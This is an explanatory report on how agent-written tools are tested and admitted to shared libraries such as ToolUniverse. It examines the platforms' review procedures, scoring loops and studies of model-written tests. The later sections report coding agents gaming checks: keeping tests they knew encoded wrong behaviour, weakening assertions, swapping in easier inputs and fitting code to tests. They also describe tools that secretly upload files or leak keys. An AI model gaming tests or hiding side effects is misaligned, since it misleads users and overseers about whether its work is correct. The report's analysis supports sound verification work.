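# Acceptance testing of agent-created tools before they enter shared libraries

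## What does it mean to admit a tool that an agent wrote into a shared library?

An AI agent is software in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps, choosing each step itself and often calling other programs. A program that an agent can call is a tool, such as a function that runs a statistical test, a connector that queries a protein database, or a trained model that predicts whether a molecule will damage the liver. People wrote nearly all of the early tools. Agents now write them too, and some platforms let other users and agents call the tools that agents write.

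An agent-created tool is a function, database connector or trained model that an AI agent made and that others can call by name. A shared library is a collection of tools that users and agents other than the maker can find and call. Registration makes a tool findable and callable there. An acceptance test is any check whose result decides whether registration goes ahead. It may consist of automated tests, a comparison with published values, an expert's reading of the code, or some mixture.

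### The parts of a tool and the path of a call

A tool has four parts. The code performs the task. The description is a few lines of ordinary language about the tool's purpose. The schema lists the inputs and outputs and gives the data type of each, such as text or whole number. The dependencies are whatever else the code needs to run, such as software packages, a remote database, a model's weights or an access key.

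*ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents an open biomedical platform that held 2,777 tools in July 2026. It includes the specification of one tool, which searches ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules, for molecules similar to a given one. The schema has three inputs: a required text query, a similarity threshold from 0 to 100 that defaults to 80, and a maximum number of results that defaults to 20. The code reads these values, returns an error if the query is missing, and otherwise runs the search through ChEMBL's web service. This code is a wrapper, meaning that it turns an existing database or program into a tool an agent can call. Most of the platform's tools (2,421) give access to datasets in this way.

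Writing wrappers is tedious, so it is an obvious job to give to agents. *TxAgent* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used agents to write the wrappers for an agent that answers questions about drug treatment. One agent condensed a data service's documentation into a list of capabilities. Another turned each capability into a tool specification and a rule for converting the drug-treatment agent's calls into requests the service accepts. A third ran the tools on test cases before experts reviewed the tools.

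Many AI applications reach tools on a server through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The application requests a list of the available tools, and the language model picks one based on each tool's name, description and input schema. The application then sends the server the tool's name and the chosen input values, and the server returns a result. A list of thousands of tools is too long to show a model all at once, so ToolUniverse adds a search step, which matches the request against the tools' descriptions by keyword, by similarity of meaning, or by asking a language model to choose. The agent therefore relies on the description both to find a tool and to decide how to call it.

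ToolUniverse checks the types and structure of a tool's inputs before running it. If the tool's maker supplies an output schema, the protocol requires the server to return structured results that match it. If a tool fails while running, the result includes an error flag, and the model can correct its input and try again. These checks concern the form of the data, so a wrong number of the right type passes.

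### A tool that returns nine bases instead of ten

One example is a tool that returns the DNA sequence for a genomic interval, a stretch of a chromosome between two positions. Genomics has two common ways of writing an interval. Several file formats count from 1 and include both ends, while the BED format (Browser Extensible Data) counts from 0 and excludes the end. The 101st through 110th bases are written as 101, 110 in the first convention and 100, 110 in BED.

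The UCSC Genome Browser, a website for viewing genomes, uses both conventions. Its pages display positions counted from 1, while its database tables store them in the BED convention. Converting from the displayed form to the stored form requires subtracting 1 from the start and leaving the end alone. Length is easier to compute in the stored form, where it is end minus start (110 − 100 = 10), than in the displayed form, which requires adding 1 (110 − 101 + 1 = 10).

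Now suppose an agent writes the sequence tool with this description: "Returns the DNA sequence of a genomic interval. Positions count from 1 and include both ends." The code passes the two positions unchanged to a routine that takes BED coordinates. A caller who wants bases 101 to 110 enters 101 and 110, as the description requires. The routine reads 101 as a BED start, which is the 102nd base, so the caller gets nine bases instead of ten.

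| Numbers that reach the BED routine | Bases returned | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 110 | 101 to 110 | 10, correct |
| 101, 110 | 102 to 110 | 9, first base missing |
| 101, 111 | 102 to 111 | 10, but shifted by one |

Careful people also make the mistake in the last row. Under the UCSC Genome Browser's explanation of its conventions, a reader argued that a variant at position 11008 should have the BED coordinates 11008, 11009, adding 1 to both numbers. The browser's staff replied that this would point to the next base, and that the correct entry was 11007, 11008. Oxbow's *Coordinate conventions*, the documentation for a genomic data package, ranks mixing conventions among the most common sources of off-by-one bugs in bioinformatics. Counting from 0 or 1 and including or excluding the end are separate choices, so the same site can be written in four ways. Plastid's *Coordinate systems used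 in genomics* writes one six-base site as 11 to 17, 11 to 16, 12 to 18 and 12 to 17.

Nothing in the call catches the nine-base answer. The inputs are whole numbers, as the schema requires, and the output is a valid string of DNA letters with nine letters or ten. The call returns no error flag. This is a silent failure, meaning a call that appears to succeed but returns incomplete or wrong information.

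### A script, a private library and a shared library

How much harm the missing base does depends on who calls the tool and what they know about it.

An agent often writes a few lines of code, runs them once and moves on. The agent can see the code, the task and the output together, and so can a person reading the log. If nine letters come back where the task called for ten, the agent may notice, and if it doesn't, one result is wrong.

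An agent may also keep its code as a private library and reuse it in later tasks. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) compares several designs for reuse. In one, the agent can use a tool made for one problem on every later problem, so the order of the problems changes the results. An early mistake can presumably carry over to later problems too. If the agent no longer has the code in view when it reuses a tool, it depends on the description, much as a stranger would. Still, the later tasks tend to resemble the one the tool was made for, and whoever runs the agent can repair the tool and knows which work depended on it.

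A shared library removes those protections. The caller didn't see the tool being made, doesn't know which inputs the maker had in mind, and may want it for something the maker never considered. In most cases the calling agent also never sees the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* that under MCP a language model chooses and calls tools based only on their names, schemas and descriptions, and that nothing in the protocol checks a description against the code. Knowing genomics well would not help a user of the sequence tool here, because the description states the convention clearly and the code doesn't follow it.

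A tool can move from private to shared use with no change to its code. Gao and colleagues assembled a collection of 211 tools, ToolUniverse, for a single agent, TxAgent. The collection has since grown into an open library of the same name. A check that was good enough for one agent with a narrow set of questions may not be good enough for callers who can ask anything.

Sharing a tool probably makes it safer against faults that produce an error message, because more users means more people to notice them. This familiar argument for open-source software holds much less for silent failures, because a caller who receives plausible but wrong output has no reason to file a report.

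When somebody does find the fault, the library's maintainers must also work out which past results it affected. For that they need a provenance record, a log of which tool, version and inputs produced each result. MCP recommends that applications log tool calls but does not require it, and in ToolUniverse such logging is optional.

### Four questions for an acceptance test

Most tests compare a tool's output with a correct answer, and software testers call the source of that answer the test oracle. For the sequence tool, the oracle could be the agent's own belief about which letters should come back, or a genome browser that displays the letters at positions 101 to 110. Using the browser makes the interval a reference case, which is an input whose correct output comes from a source independent of the tool's maker. A false acceptance occurs when a tool passes its checks and enters the library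 although it is wrong for its stated use.

"Testing" a tool can mean checking whether it runs, whether it matches its description, whether it is scientifically right for the stated use, or whether it is safe to run. None of these checks settles whether the tool is worth having. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents wrote code libraries and other agents received them as aids for 242 programming problems. The programs passed between 84.1% and 86.6% of their tests, depending on the library, and 86.4% with no library. The libraries differed mainly in how much code their users still had to write, which a test of the library's correctness would not measure.

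The easiest check is whether a tool runs. One call with valid inputs will expose a missing package, a dead web address or a crash. The faulty sequence tool passes this check because it starts, accepts two numbers and returns DNA.

Checking whether a tool matches its description means comparing text with behaviour. Shi and colleagues treat a tool as a pair, its description and its code, and call the pair inconsistent if the two differ in function or if running the code has effects that the description does not disclose. To check tools at scale, they asked a language model once whether the description and code agreed and once whether they conflicted, then had it resolve any disagreement between its answers. Of 19,200 tools on 2,214 MCP servers, 9.93% were inconsistent, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description. The most common fault was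 a description that overstated what the code did. In one case, a tool described as providing local weather forecasts looked up exchange rates.

The figure is probably a little low. When the researchers checked 400 of the verdicts by hand, they found 8 false alarms among 200 flagged tools and 5 misses among 200 cleared ones. Far more tools were cleared than flagged overall, so if those five misses are typical, the share among tools that have a description rises from 11.2% to about 13%. Five cases are weak evidence for that estimate, and the sample covers Python servers regardless of who wrote them, so it is not an error rate for agent-created tools. The result does show that mismatches are common among the tools that agents already call.

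The sequence tool fails this question only because its description is specific. If the agent had written just "Returns the DNA sequence of a genomic interval", the code would have no stated convention to violate. A tester could not call the tool inconsistent, but callers would be no better off. Shi and colleagues count a description too vague to specify what a tool does as its own type of inconsistency, which seems sensible for a shared library.

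A tool can match its description and still be scientifically wrong for its stated use. Suppose the agent fixes the counting, and the tool now returns the ten bases a caller would expect from its description. It takes them from hg19, an older version of the human reference genome, as the description states. If the tool's stated use is to check variants reported on the newer hg38, it will usually return bases from the wrong place, because positions differ between the two versions.

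With trained models the gap is wider, because a model can work exactly as described and still predict badly. In a worked case on the ToolUniverse platform, Gao and colleagues ran a toxicity model on the compound ML216 and five close relatives. The model predicted a liver injury risk of about 0.99 for all of them. Gao and colleagues treated the pattern as a hypothesis that needed laboratory data to confirm. Inspecting the model's code or description could not have settled whether it was true.

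Safety concerns what the code does besides return its output. Among the tools Shi and colleagues inspected by hand, one converted PDF files to text, supposedly on the user's own machine, but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was meant only to repeat a message back, but it appended a secret key to the reply. A sequence tool could return the right ten bases every time and also send each requested interval to a third party, which would be serious if the intervals came from a patient's genome. Tests that compare only outputs would pass it. To find the leak, a person or program would have to read the code or monitor its network traffic.

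## How do existing platforms decide which tools to admit?

ToolUniverse is the easiest platform to examine because its developers have published both a procedure for admitting tools and the working instructions that contributors follow. The procedure centers on expert judgement, while the instructions deal mostly with code quality. ToolUniverse also offers several ways to call a tool that has gone through neither.

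### ToolUniverse's procedure on paper

In the 2026 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues describe admission in four stages: automated validation, human review, a decision, and maintenance once the tool is in the library. The kind of human review depends on whether the tool draws on an authoritative data source, implements a peer-reviewed method, comes from developers who maintain it themselves, or fits none of these descriptions. The ChEMBL search would presumably count as a tool with an authoritative source. SpliceAI, a published model that predicts how DNA changes affect the way cells cut and join RNA, would count as a peer-reviewed method. A function that an agent wrote for one analysis would fit none of the descriptions.

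Sorting tools by origin is a sensible way to allocate reviewers' time. ChEMBL's curators have already reviewed its data, so a reviewer of a ChEMBL tool need not repeat that work. But a tool's origin is evidence about the underlying resource, not about the new code in an agent-created wrapper. The sequence tool that returns nine bases would still drop a base if it took its sequence from the UCSC Genome Browser, a highly trusted source in genomics. Similarly, if an agent retrains a published model on other data, the published accuracy figures apply only to the original model.

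Reviewers have to judge some matters of scientific convention. One ToolUniverse tool tests whether adverse events in a clinical trial were more severe in one treatment arm. It assigns each participant the highest severity grade among their adverse events and excludes participants who had none. Gao and colleagues ran it on a trial of the tuberculosis vaccine BCG in healthcare workers. Among the 791 remaining participants, vaccination was associated with higher severity (odds ratio 1.53, 95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.01).

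The arithmetic may be correct, but vaccination can influence who has an adverse event, so the filter may undo the balance that randomisation created. A caller who doesn't know about the filter could then mistake the ratio for the vaccine's effect. Gao and colleagues are careful to read the result as a safety signal from a secondary analysis, and they point out that the same finding can appear as 0.65 if the other arm is the reference group. An automated test could confirm the calculation, but someone who knows some statistics has to decide whether the filter suits the tool's stated use.

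### The review requirement in 2025

The text from autumn 2025 already describes human review before a tool was included. The developers generated sample inputs for each tool, covering typical uses and edge cases, and recorded the outputs. Scientific experts judged whether the outputs were correct, interpretable and consistent with existing knowledge in the field. Automated checkers also ran each tool on the sample inputs and revised its description to match its behaviour. After admission, the developers monitored the tools and handled bug reports. Throughout, they gave priority to trusted sources, such as published methods and resources that US health agencies already use.

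That account omits the number of samples and experts per tool. It also omits the number of tools that failed, so it is hard to know how demanding the evaluation was.

Another limit of the automated checkers for agent-created tools is that when a tool's description and code disagree, they change the description. This would fix the sequence tool, because the new description would tell callers to supply BED coordinates, which the unchanged code handles correctly. But if the code contains a wrong formula, the checker can at best describe the wrong calculation accurately.

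By 2026 the ToolUniverse developers had turned their preference for trusted sources into classes that determine how reviewers treat a tool. In 2025 they had written that their measures ensured standards of correctness, reproducibility and scientific reliability. But in 2026, after the library had more than quadrupled from just over 600 tools, they wrote that ToolUniverse does not by itself certify scientific correctness and that a scientist has to stay involved. The later wording seems more accurate.

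### What contributors have to supply

People outside the development team submit a tool as a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's public code on the GitHub website that the maintainers can accept or decline. The review appears in Zitnik Lab's *Contributing to ToolUniverse*, part of the documentation from the Harvard research group that develops the platform. It has four parts:

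1. Software runs the tests and checks the code's style and data types.
2. Maintainers review the quality and design of the code.
3. A documentation review looks at whether the explanations are clear and complete.
4. A final round of testing verifies that the tool works as expected.

The review criteria are that the code follows project standards, the tests provide adequate coverage, the documentation is complete and clear, the effect on performance is acceptable, and any change that breaks existing uses is justified. The list does not include scientific correctness. This may well be covered by "works as expected", and a maintainer who knows the field would be unlikely to accept an obviously wrong formula, but the page does not tell contributors what evidence of correctness to provide.

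The most specific requirement is test coverage above 90%. Coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during its tests, which is a poor guide to whether its answers are right. The faulty sequence tool is only a few lines long, and a single call runs all of them. A test that only checks that one call returns DNA letters would reach 100% coverage.

The sample tests in the documentation are weaker still. Zitnik Lab's *Contributing Tools to ToolUniverse*, an older and longer guide, requires contributors to replace external services with mocks during testing. A mock is a stand-in that returns a prepared reply, so tests run quickly and don't fail when a database is down, but they never query the real database. If the contributor or their agent has misunderstood what the database returns, the mock will contain the same misunderstanding and the test will pass.

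One sample test from Zitnik Lab has a mock return a placeholder and then checks only that ToolUniverse returned something, so an error message would pass. The older guide also has a template for testing a tool inside the platform. That test passes if the tool's status is either "success" or "error", so a tool that reported an error on every call would pass.

A conscientious person would replace these templates with something better, but an agent given the same guide as its instructions may copy them unchanged. The guides have other flaws that an agent could take literally. The ten-step overview in Zitnik Lab's *Contributing Local Tools to ToolUniverse* marks unit tests as optional, while a list of common mistakes further down the page requires coverage above 90%. The page's sample tool converts text to capitals, and one of its tests checks that an empty input returns a result labelled as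 a success.

Some sample security code in the Zitnik Lab guide is more worrying. It deletes characters from a user's query that attackers sometimes exploit, including the greater-than sign, which geneticists use to write DNA substitutions. For example, c.76A>T means that an A at position 76 has become a T. The code would turn this into c.76AT, which is not valid notation for that variant. It also deletes the backslash, which can carry information about a molecule's shape in SMILES, a common text format for chemical structures. A variant-lookup tool that copied this code could pass every style check and every mocked test and still search for the wrong thing.

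The pull request template has fields for details of the data source, including its version, access rules and coverage, which will help anyone who later needs to trace where a result came from. It has no field for a reference case. Entering one known answer and its source would take a few minutes and would probably have exposed the error in the nine-base tool. The guide's examples of common review feedback concern code style, tests, documentation and interface design, and they don't mention reference cases either.

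Zitnik Lab explains that ToolUniverse automatically finds any properly marked tool in its source folder, so the maintainers in effect register a tool when they accept its pull request. The contributor must then maintain the tool, for example by watching for problems that users report and updating it when an outside database changes.

### Ways to add a tool without review

None of this applies to a person who wants a tool only for their own copy of ToolUniverse. Zitnik Lab's *Local Tools Tutorial* shows the simplest method, using a protein molecular weight calculator as the example. The user writes the function in a file saved anywhere on the computer and places a decorator above it, a one-line marker that registers the function when Python loads the file. The documentation describes no review for tools added this way, and they hardly need one because the library is private.

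ToolUniverse's instructions for custom tools, written as a skill file that an agent can load and follow, describe two further routes. The first is a designated workspace folder, from which the platform loads every tool when it starts. Some of these tools need no code, just a configuration file that points to a web service. The second is a plugin, a package that a maker distributes and other people install with one command, after which its tools load automatically. The instructions describe no review by ToolUniverse's maintainers before a plugin circulates.

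The platform supplies a test command for custom tools. It runs the maker's example inputs and checks that a result came back and that it matches the output schema, if the maker provided one. The maker can also specify a status and certain fields that the result must contain. The instructions warn that an empty list counts as a valid list, so "a completely broken tool can pass all tests silently". They advise the maker to pick examples that return real results and to try them against the live service first.

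That advice matters because an empty list can come from a broken tool or a narrow query, and the maker can't tell which without looking at the service directly. The instructions mention a very specific search phrase that returns nothing from some services even though the tool works, because those services need every word to appear in a title. The instructions also don't require a tool to pass the test before it can be loaded.

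The most open way to add tools to ToolUniverse is through remote servers. With the method in Zitnik Lab's *MCP Integration*, a user writes a short configuration file containing the addresses of one or more MCP servers, and ToolUniverse discovers and loads the tools it finds there. The page includes advice to test the integration thoroughly but describes no review of the tools. According to Zitnik Lab's *tooluniverse.mcp_integration module*, the tools go into "this ToolUniverse instance", meaning the user's running copy of the platform, so they aren't added to the main library.

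Zitnik Lab's *MCP Tool Registration Tutorial* explains how the owner of a local tool can expose it through a server so that other copies of ToolUniverse can call it. Once the owner has set up a server and given users its address, the tool can move from private to shared use without the maintainers knowing.

Remote loading also complicates the review of the main library. The library's own tools include loaders that bring in tools from servers for TxAgent and for two families of protein models, Boltz and ESM. A reviewer can approve the loader, but the tools behind it run on a server whose operator could change them without a new pull request. The developers presumably know and trust these operators, but approving a loader is still different from approving code that stays the same until somebody proposes a change.

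Most users would probably accept unreviewed tools in their own copy of ToolUniverse if they could tell them apart from reviewed ones. Gao and colleagues designed remote tools to work like standard ones once registered, which is convenient but hides the difference. In the 2025 text, a tool's specification has no field for review status. Remote tools can carry a prefix in their names, such as "remote_", but it is optional and indicates only where a tool came from. An agent choosing between two tools with similar descriptions therefore cannot see that an expert has reviewed one of them. The missing review status will matter more as ToolUniverse's generator, which writes and scores a tool from a plain-language request, makes new tools easier to produce.

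### Biomni, STELLA and BioContextAI

A Stanford-led group released Biomni, a general-purpose biomedical agent, in 2025. To choose its tools, the group had an agent go through publications in 25 biomedical fields and identify the tools, databases and protocols that researchers use. The resulting environment had 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. This resembles ToolUniverse's use of origin as evidence, since a method that appears in published work has at least some standing in its field. It also has the same weakness, because publication of a method provides no evidence about a new function written to carry it out. Outsiders can propose additions through GitHub, where the project's maintainers decide what to accept. Users can also add functions and MCP servers to their own copy of the agent.

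STELLA, another biomedical agent system from 2025, adds to its own toolset as it works. The abstract of its paper describes a Tool Creation Agent that automatically discovers new bioinformatics tools and integrates them into a collection called the "Tool Ocean". The abstract does not mention a check between discovery and integration. Skipping such a check may be tolerable while the collection remains private to STELLA.

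BioContextAI runs a community registry of biomedical MCP servers. Unlike in ToolUniverse, each entry describes a whole server, which may offer many tools and usually stays under its maker's control. Users find a server through the registry, then connect to it themselves and get whatever tools it offers at the time. Such a registry can reasonably check that an entry is complete and that the server is relevant to biomedicine. Checking every tool's answers would be much more work, and the maintainers would have to repeat it whenever a server changed.

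### Marketplaces that screen for malicious code

Open marketplaces such as ClawHub let members of the public publish agent skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that teach an agent to do a particular job. The marketplaces screen skills for malicious code. That is a reasonable priority when strangers publish scripts that run on other people's computers, but it doesn't protect against wrong answers, so the nine-base tool, which contains nothing malicious, would pass. ToolUniverse's published criteria for pull requests cover tests and documentation but do not list a search for hidden data transfers, like the one Shi and colleagues found in the PDF converter, although a maintainer who reads the code might notice one.

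| Platform and route | Who may submit | Checks described | Who decides | What users can call without central review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolUniverse, main library | Anyone, by pull request | Automated tests and style checks, code and documentation review; expert review that depends on origin | Maintainers | Tools behind an approved loader, if the server's operator changes them |
| ToolUniverse, local function or workspace folder | The user | Optional test command | The user | Everything the user adds |
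| ToolUniverse, plugin | Anyone who publishes a package | Optional test command | The person who installs it | Every tool in the package |
| ToolUniverse, remote MCP server | Anyone who runs a server | Advice to test the integration | The user who enters the address | Every tool that loads from the server |
| Biomni | Anyone, through GitHub | Maintainers' review of the proposed change | Maintainers | Functions and servers that users add to their own copy |
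| STELLA | Its Tool Creation Agent | None in the paper's abstract | The system itself | Tools that the agent integrates automatically |
| BioContextAI registry | Developers of biomedical MCP servers | Review of the entry | Registry maintainers | Tools that a listed server adds or changes later |
| ClawHub | Members of the public | Screening for malicious code | The marketplace | Any skill that passes, whether or not its answers are right |

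## What does it show when a tool passes tests written by the agent that made it?

An agent that writes a tool can usually write the tests for it too. ToolUniverse's Tool Discoverer automates both steps, turning a plain-language request into a working tool, then running and scoring it. In the published code, the test run counts for less than the published description suggests.

### How the Tool Discoverer scores a tool

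In the process that Gao and colleagues describe, the system first searches GitHub, the Python package index PyPI and ToolUniverse's existing tools for code it can use as a pattern. It then writes a specification, with the tool's name, description, inputs and outputs, followed by the implementation. Next it runs the tool on test inputs that it generated itself and scores it from 0 to 10 on functionality, reliability, maintainability, performance and test coverage, then combines the five into a weighted overall score. If that score is below the target, which is 9 for tools meant for deployment, the system revises the tool and scores it again until it reaches the target or runs out of rounds. An expert still has to review the tool before it is registered, whatever its score.

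ToolUniverse's published code for this loop is simpler. One call to a language model produces both the implementation and the specification, which includes the test inputs. For the sequence tool, a test input might be a chromosome name with the positions 101 and 110. The template the model follows has no place for the expected output. The default target is 8.5, and the loop runs for at most two rounds unless the user asks for more. ToolUniverse's documentation for another version of the code gives a default target of 9.5.

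In each round, a script runs the tool on the test inputs. A test passes if the result has nothing in its "error" field, and the provisional score is the share of tests that pass, multiplied by ten. The faulty sequence tool would score 10, because it returns nine letters of DNA and no error. A tool that returned an empty record for every input would also score 10. A crash also counts as a pass if the exception escapes the platform's error handling, because the log of that call then has no "error" field where the scorer looks for one. This is probably rare, since the template for generated tools catches exceptions and reports them as errors.

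The loop then sends the tool to CodeQualityAnalyzer, which ToolUniverse's documentation page *Tool Discovery Agents* classes as an agentic tool, meaning that a language model does the work. If the model's reply contains an overall score, that score replaces the provisional one. The loop has no formula of its own for weighting the five dimensions, so when everything works as intended, the final score is the language model's judgement.

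The test run can influence that judgement only through the number of tests and the number of passes. According to the documentation, this input includes the tool's actual outputs, but the loop sends only the counts. The model also receives the input schema, the first two test inputs, the first 200 characters of the description and the first 2,000 characters of the code.

These limits could cut off details the model needs to judge a tool. ToolUniverse's *devtu-create-tool*, a set of instructions for agents that write tools, recommends descriptions of 150 to 250 characters. If the coordinate convention comes at the end of a description, the model may not see it when judging the code. A limit of 2,000 characters covers roughly 50 lines, so the model judges only the beginning of a longer tool.

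A model that reads the code can still find errors that this kind of test run never would. The sequence tool is short and its description has fewer than 100 characters, so the model would receive both in full. If it knew that the routine takes BED coordinates, it might notice that the code doesn't subtract 1 from the start. But it would also be told that every test had passed. The model's score can override a bad test result as well as a good one. If the script can't load a tool, no tests run and the provisional score is 0, but the model's score replaces it. Presumably most models would mark down a tool with no completed tests.

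When the score is too low, another model call revises the tool. Only this step receives the tool's actual outputs, and a tool that reaches the target score in the first round skips it. The revision can change any part of the specification, including the test inputs, so if an input causes an error, the model may repair the code or swap the input for an easier one. After the last round, the system scores the tool once more and saves the files, even if the score is still below the target.

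Gao and colleagues have not published an error rate for generated tools. They evaluated the Tool Discoverer together with the rest of the platform by measuring how well agents answered biology questions with and without ToolUniverse. The results therefore can't show how many generated tools were wrong.

### Where the expected answer comes from

The Tool Discoverer's tests have no expected answers, so they can't include incorrect ones. A conventional test needs an expected answer, and the difficulty of finding a trustworthy source for it is known as the oracle problem. An agent testing its own tool can conveniently get the answer by running the code and copying the output into the test, or by working it out from its own understanding of the task.

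Suppose the agent that wrote the sequence tool takes the first option. It runs the tool on positions 101 and 110, gets nine letters and writes a test that expects those nine letters. The test will pass until somebody corrects the tool, and then it will fail.

Now suppose the agent writes the test before the code. It calculates that the interval should contain end minus start letters, or 110 − 101 = 9. That formula is right for the BED convention but wrong for the one in the tool's description. The agent then writes code with the same mistake, so the code returns nine letters and passes. The agent never copied the code's output into the test, and a log of its work would show that the test came first. Writing the test first doesn't help because the agent misread the convention.

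Most research systems that generate tests risk the copying error. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a survey, reports that the prompt for a model-written oracle usually contains the program under test, and that 60% of the approaches include the code of the specific function. The model needs names and data types to write a test that runs, but it also sees from the code what the program currently does. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, treats oracle correctness as a central unsolved problem because a test's expectations can match a faulty implementation.

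### How often model-written tests protect a fault

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured the copying error directly. They took 145 past changes to the widely used Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted small faults in the code around each change. They kept only faults that the library's own tests had missed but that some test could detect. They then gave a language model the old code and the faulty new code and had it write a test. The model could revise the test for up to six turns, until it passed and covered the changed lines.

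The researchers ran each test on both the faulty code and the correct code. Depending on the library, between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty version and failed on the correct one. The researchers call these tests fault-enforcing, and the nine-letter test is an example. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and revealed the fault. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions, so they gave no information about the fault.

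Even this small share of useful tests is higher than the usual practice would produce. Systems that generate tests normally keep a test only if it passes on the existing code. Any test that reveals a fault fails on that code, so these systems would revise or discard it. Charoosaei and colleagues had to keep some failing tests on purpose to count them. Similarly, if a platform requires an agent to submit a tool with passing tests and the tool is faulty, the agent must have changed or deleted, before submitting, any test that revealed the fault.

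The experiment's percentages are not estimates for agent-created tools. The planted faults had already escaped a mature set of tests, so they were harder to find than an average bug. The model was also asked to write regression tests, which are meant to preserve current behaviour, whereas an agent that makes a tool can at least compare it with the user's request. But the model's task was easier in one respect, because it had not written the fault itself. An agent that misread the coordinate rule while writing the code could misread it again while writing the tests.

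The loss also appears with single functions. In an earlier study cited by Charoosaei and colleagues, tests that a model wrote from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise. Charoosaei and colleagues also followed the fault-enforcing tests through later changes to the three libraries, and 83% to 91% still passed only on the faulty code. A maintainer who later corrects the sequence tool will therefore probably see a test fail and have to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

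### High test scores on code that may be wrong

Modern coding agents are nevertheless good at writing tests by the usual measures. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and had Codex (with GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (with Claude Opus 5) and Cursor (with Grok 4.6) replace them. To compare the results, they planted up to 120 small bugs in each project, such as swapping a plus for a minus or adding 1 to a number. A set of tests' mutation score is the share of planted bugs it detects.

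All three agents beat the human-written tests on average. Their lead shrank as projects grew, and on projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines Codex only matched the human tests. Most agent-created tools are far smaller than that, so this result is encouraging for them.

However, a mutation score is calculated by treating the existing code as correct. If the sequence tool's tests expect the nine letters from 102 to 110, they will fail after nearly any change to the positions, including the correction the tool needs, which is to subtract 1 from the start. That failure would count as a detected bug and raise the mutation score. A high score is good evidence that the tests describe the code's behaviour closely, but it doesn't show whether that behaviour is right.

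The number of passing tests is also a poor guide. Claude Code wrote more than seven times as many tests as the humans had, but each covered an average of 2.2 lines of code, compared with 8.5 for a human-written test and 11.6 for one from Codex. Pasternak and colleagues also replaced the body of each function with a stub that did nothing and counted how many tests still passed. The share that still passed was highest for Claude Code, and it was higher in C++ and Rust than in Python. The Tool Discoverer's provisional score would do badly on this check, because a tool that only returned an empty record would keep all its passes.

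The most relevant part of the study for acceptance testing is its analysis of how Codex worked, based on logs of 675 runs on 225 projects. In 75 runs (11.1%), the final tests kept a faulty oracle. In some of these, the agent recognised that the code's behaviour was wrong but wrote a test that preserved it. In others, it weakened a check until it no longer tested the intended property. Separately, in 15.3% of runs, the agent left relevant code unread or knowingly omitted something it should have tested.

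The 11.1% figure may underestimate the rate for new tools. The projects came with passing human-written tests, so presumably most of their code was right and the agent had few errors to preserve. The figure also relies on evidence in the logs, and an agent that misreads a rule without noticing leaves much less evidence than one that spots a bug and tests around it.

Agents could avoid some of this by starting from tests that somebody else wrote. When an agent turns a published method into a tool, the original software often has its own tests, which the agent can translate into the new language. Pasternak and colleagues tried this with 50 projects that they converted from C++ to Rust. The original human tests had an average mutation score (the share of planted bugs that tests detect) of 0.56, and the translated tests scored between 0.49 and 0.51 depending on the agent. In 55% of projects the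 translated tests detected fewer planted bugs than the originals, and in the worst case the score fell by nearly 70%. Translated tests are worth having, but a reviewer can't assume they check everything the originals did.

### Changing the test, or the code, until they agree

An agent can also make a test pass by choosing an input that can't fail. The instructions in *devtu-create-tool* attribute 90% of failures to seven mistakes, including fake test examples. They tell agents to use real identifiers, such as 7157 for the human gene TP53, instead of made-up ones like "TEST123". The Tool Discoverer would benefit from this advice, because the sample specification it shows to its model has "test_value" as a test input.

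A test that uses an invented identifier can return an empty list, which passes both here and in the platform's test command for custom tools. If the database rejects the identifier instead, the test fails even though the tool may work. The script that contributors must run handles rejections fairly well, because it reports "not found" responses separately as a sign of a bad example. It also checks that the response fits the tool's output schema. If it doesn't, contributors are instructed to fix the response or update the schema, so an agent can pass by doing whichever is easier. The script skips tools whose access key is missing, so a clean run may not have called them.

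Even with real identifiers as inputs, the test script has no correct answers to compare the outputs against. A tool that receives the gene symbol BRCA1 and returns a well-formed record for a different gene still passes.

Coding agents also seem to favour tests that avoid real services. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) finds that they add mocks more often than other contributors do, and suggests that tests with mocks may be easier to generate and less effective at checking real interactions. This is a serious weakness when the tool is a wrapper, because most of what it does is interact with an outside service.

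When a test has an expected answer, an agent can fit the code to it. A crude version of the sequence tool could store the ten letters for positions 101 to 110 and return them whenever it receives those numbers. It would pass that test and fail on every other interval. A simple defence is to test the tool on inputs the agent has not seen.

An agent can also fit its code to a wrong test in good faith. Suppose its code correctly returns ten letters, but its test expects nine. When the test fails, the agent has to decide which of the two is wrong. If it trusts the test, it will remove the correct subtraction and break a working tool. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), a study of agents that repair software, warns that wrong expectations in agent-written tests can redirect a repair in this way.

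Bad tests can reject correct tools as well as accept faulty ones. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) examines sixteen model-written oracles, eight from StarCoder and eight from GPT-4o. Some failed correct code for trivial reasons. One StarCoder oracle relied on a method that didn't exist, and GPT-4o sometimes compared two plain values with a function meant for arrays. Both models are old and sixteen cases are few, so newer agents may well avoid these mistakes, especially if they can run their tests and fix the ones that won't start. But an agent can't tell from a failed test alone whether the test expects the wrong result or the tool has a bug.

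### Does a separate test-writer help?

An obvious remedy is to have something other than the tool's author write the tests, such as a second model that never sees the code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) does this for expected outputs. The researchers gave a model the task description and test inputs, but not the implementation, and asked it what the output should be. They withheld the code because of evidence, which they cite, that a model shown faulty code leans towards that code's behaviour.

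This should stop the copying error, and the fall in detection from 25% to 14% suggests, though only indirectly, that the gain could be substantial. A direct test would give the same agent-created tools to their makers and to separate test-writers and count the faults each group found. Neither Pasternak and colleagues nor Charoosaei and colleagues made that comparison.

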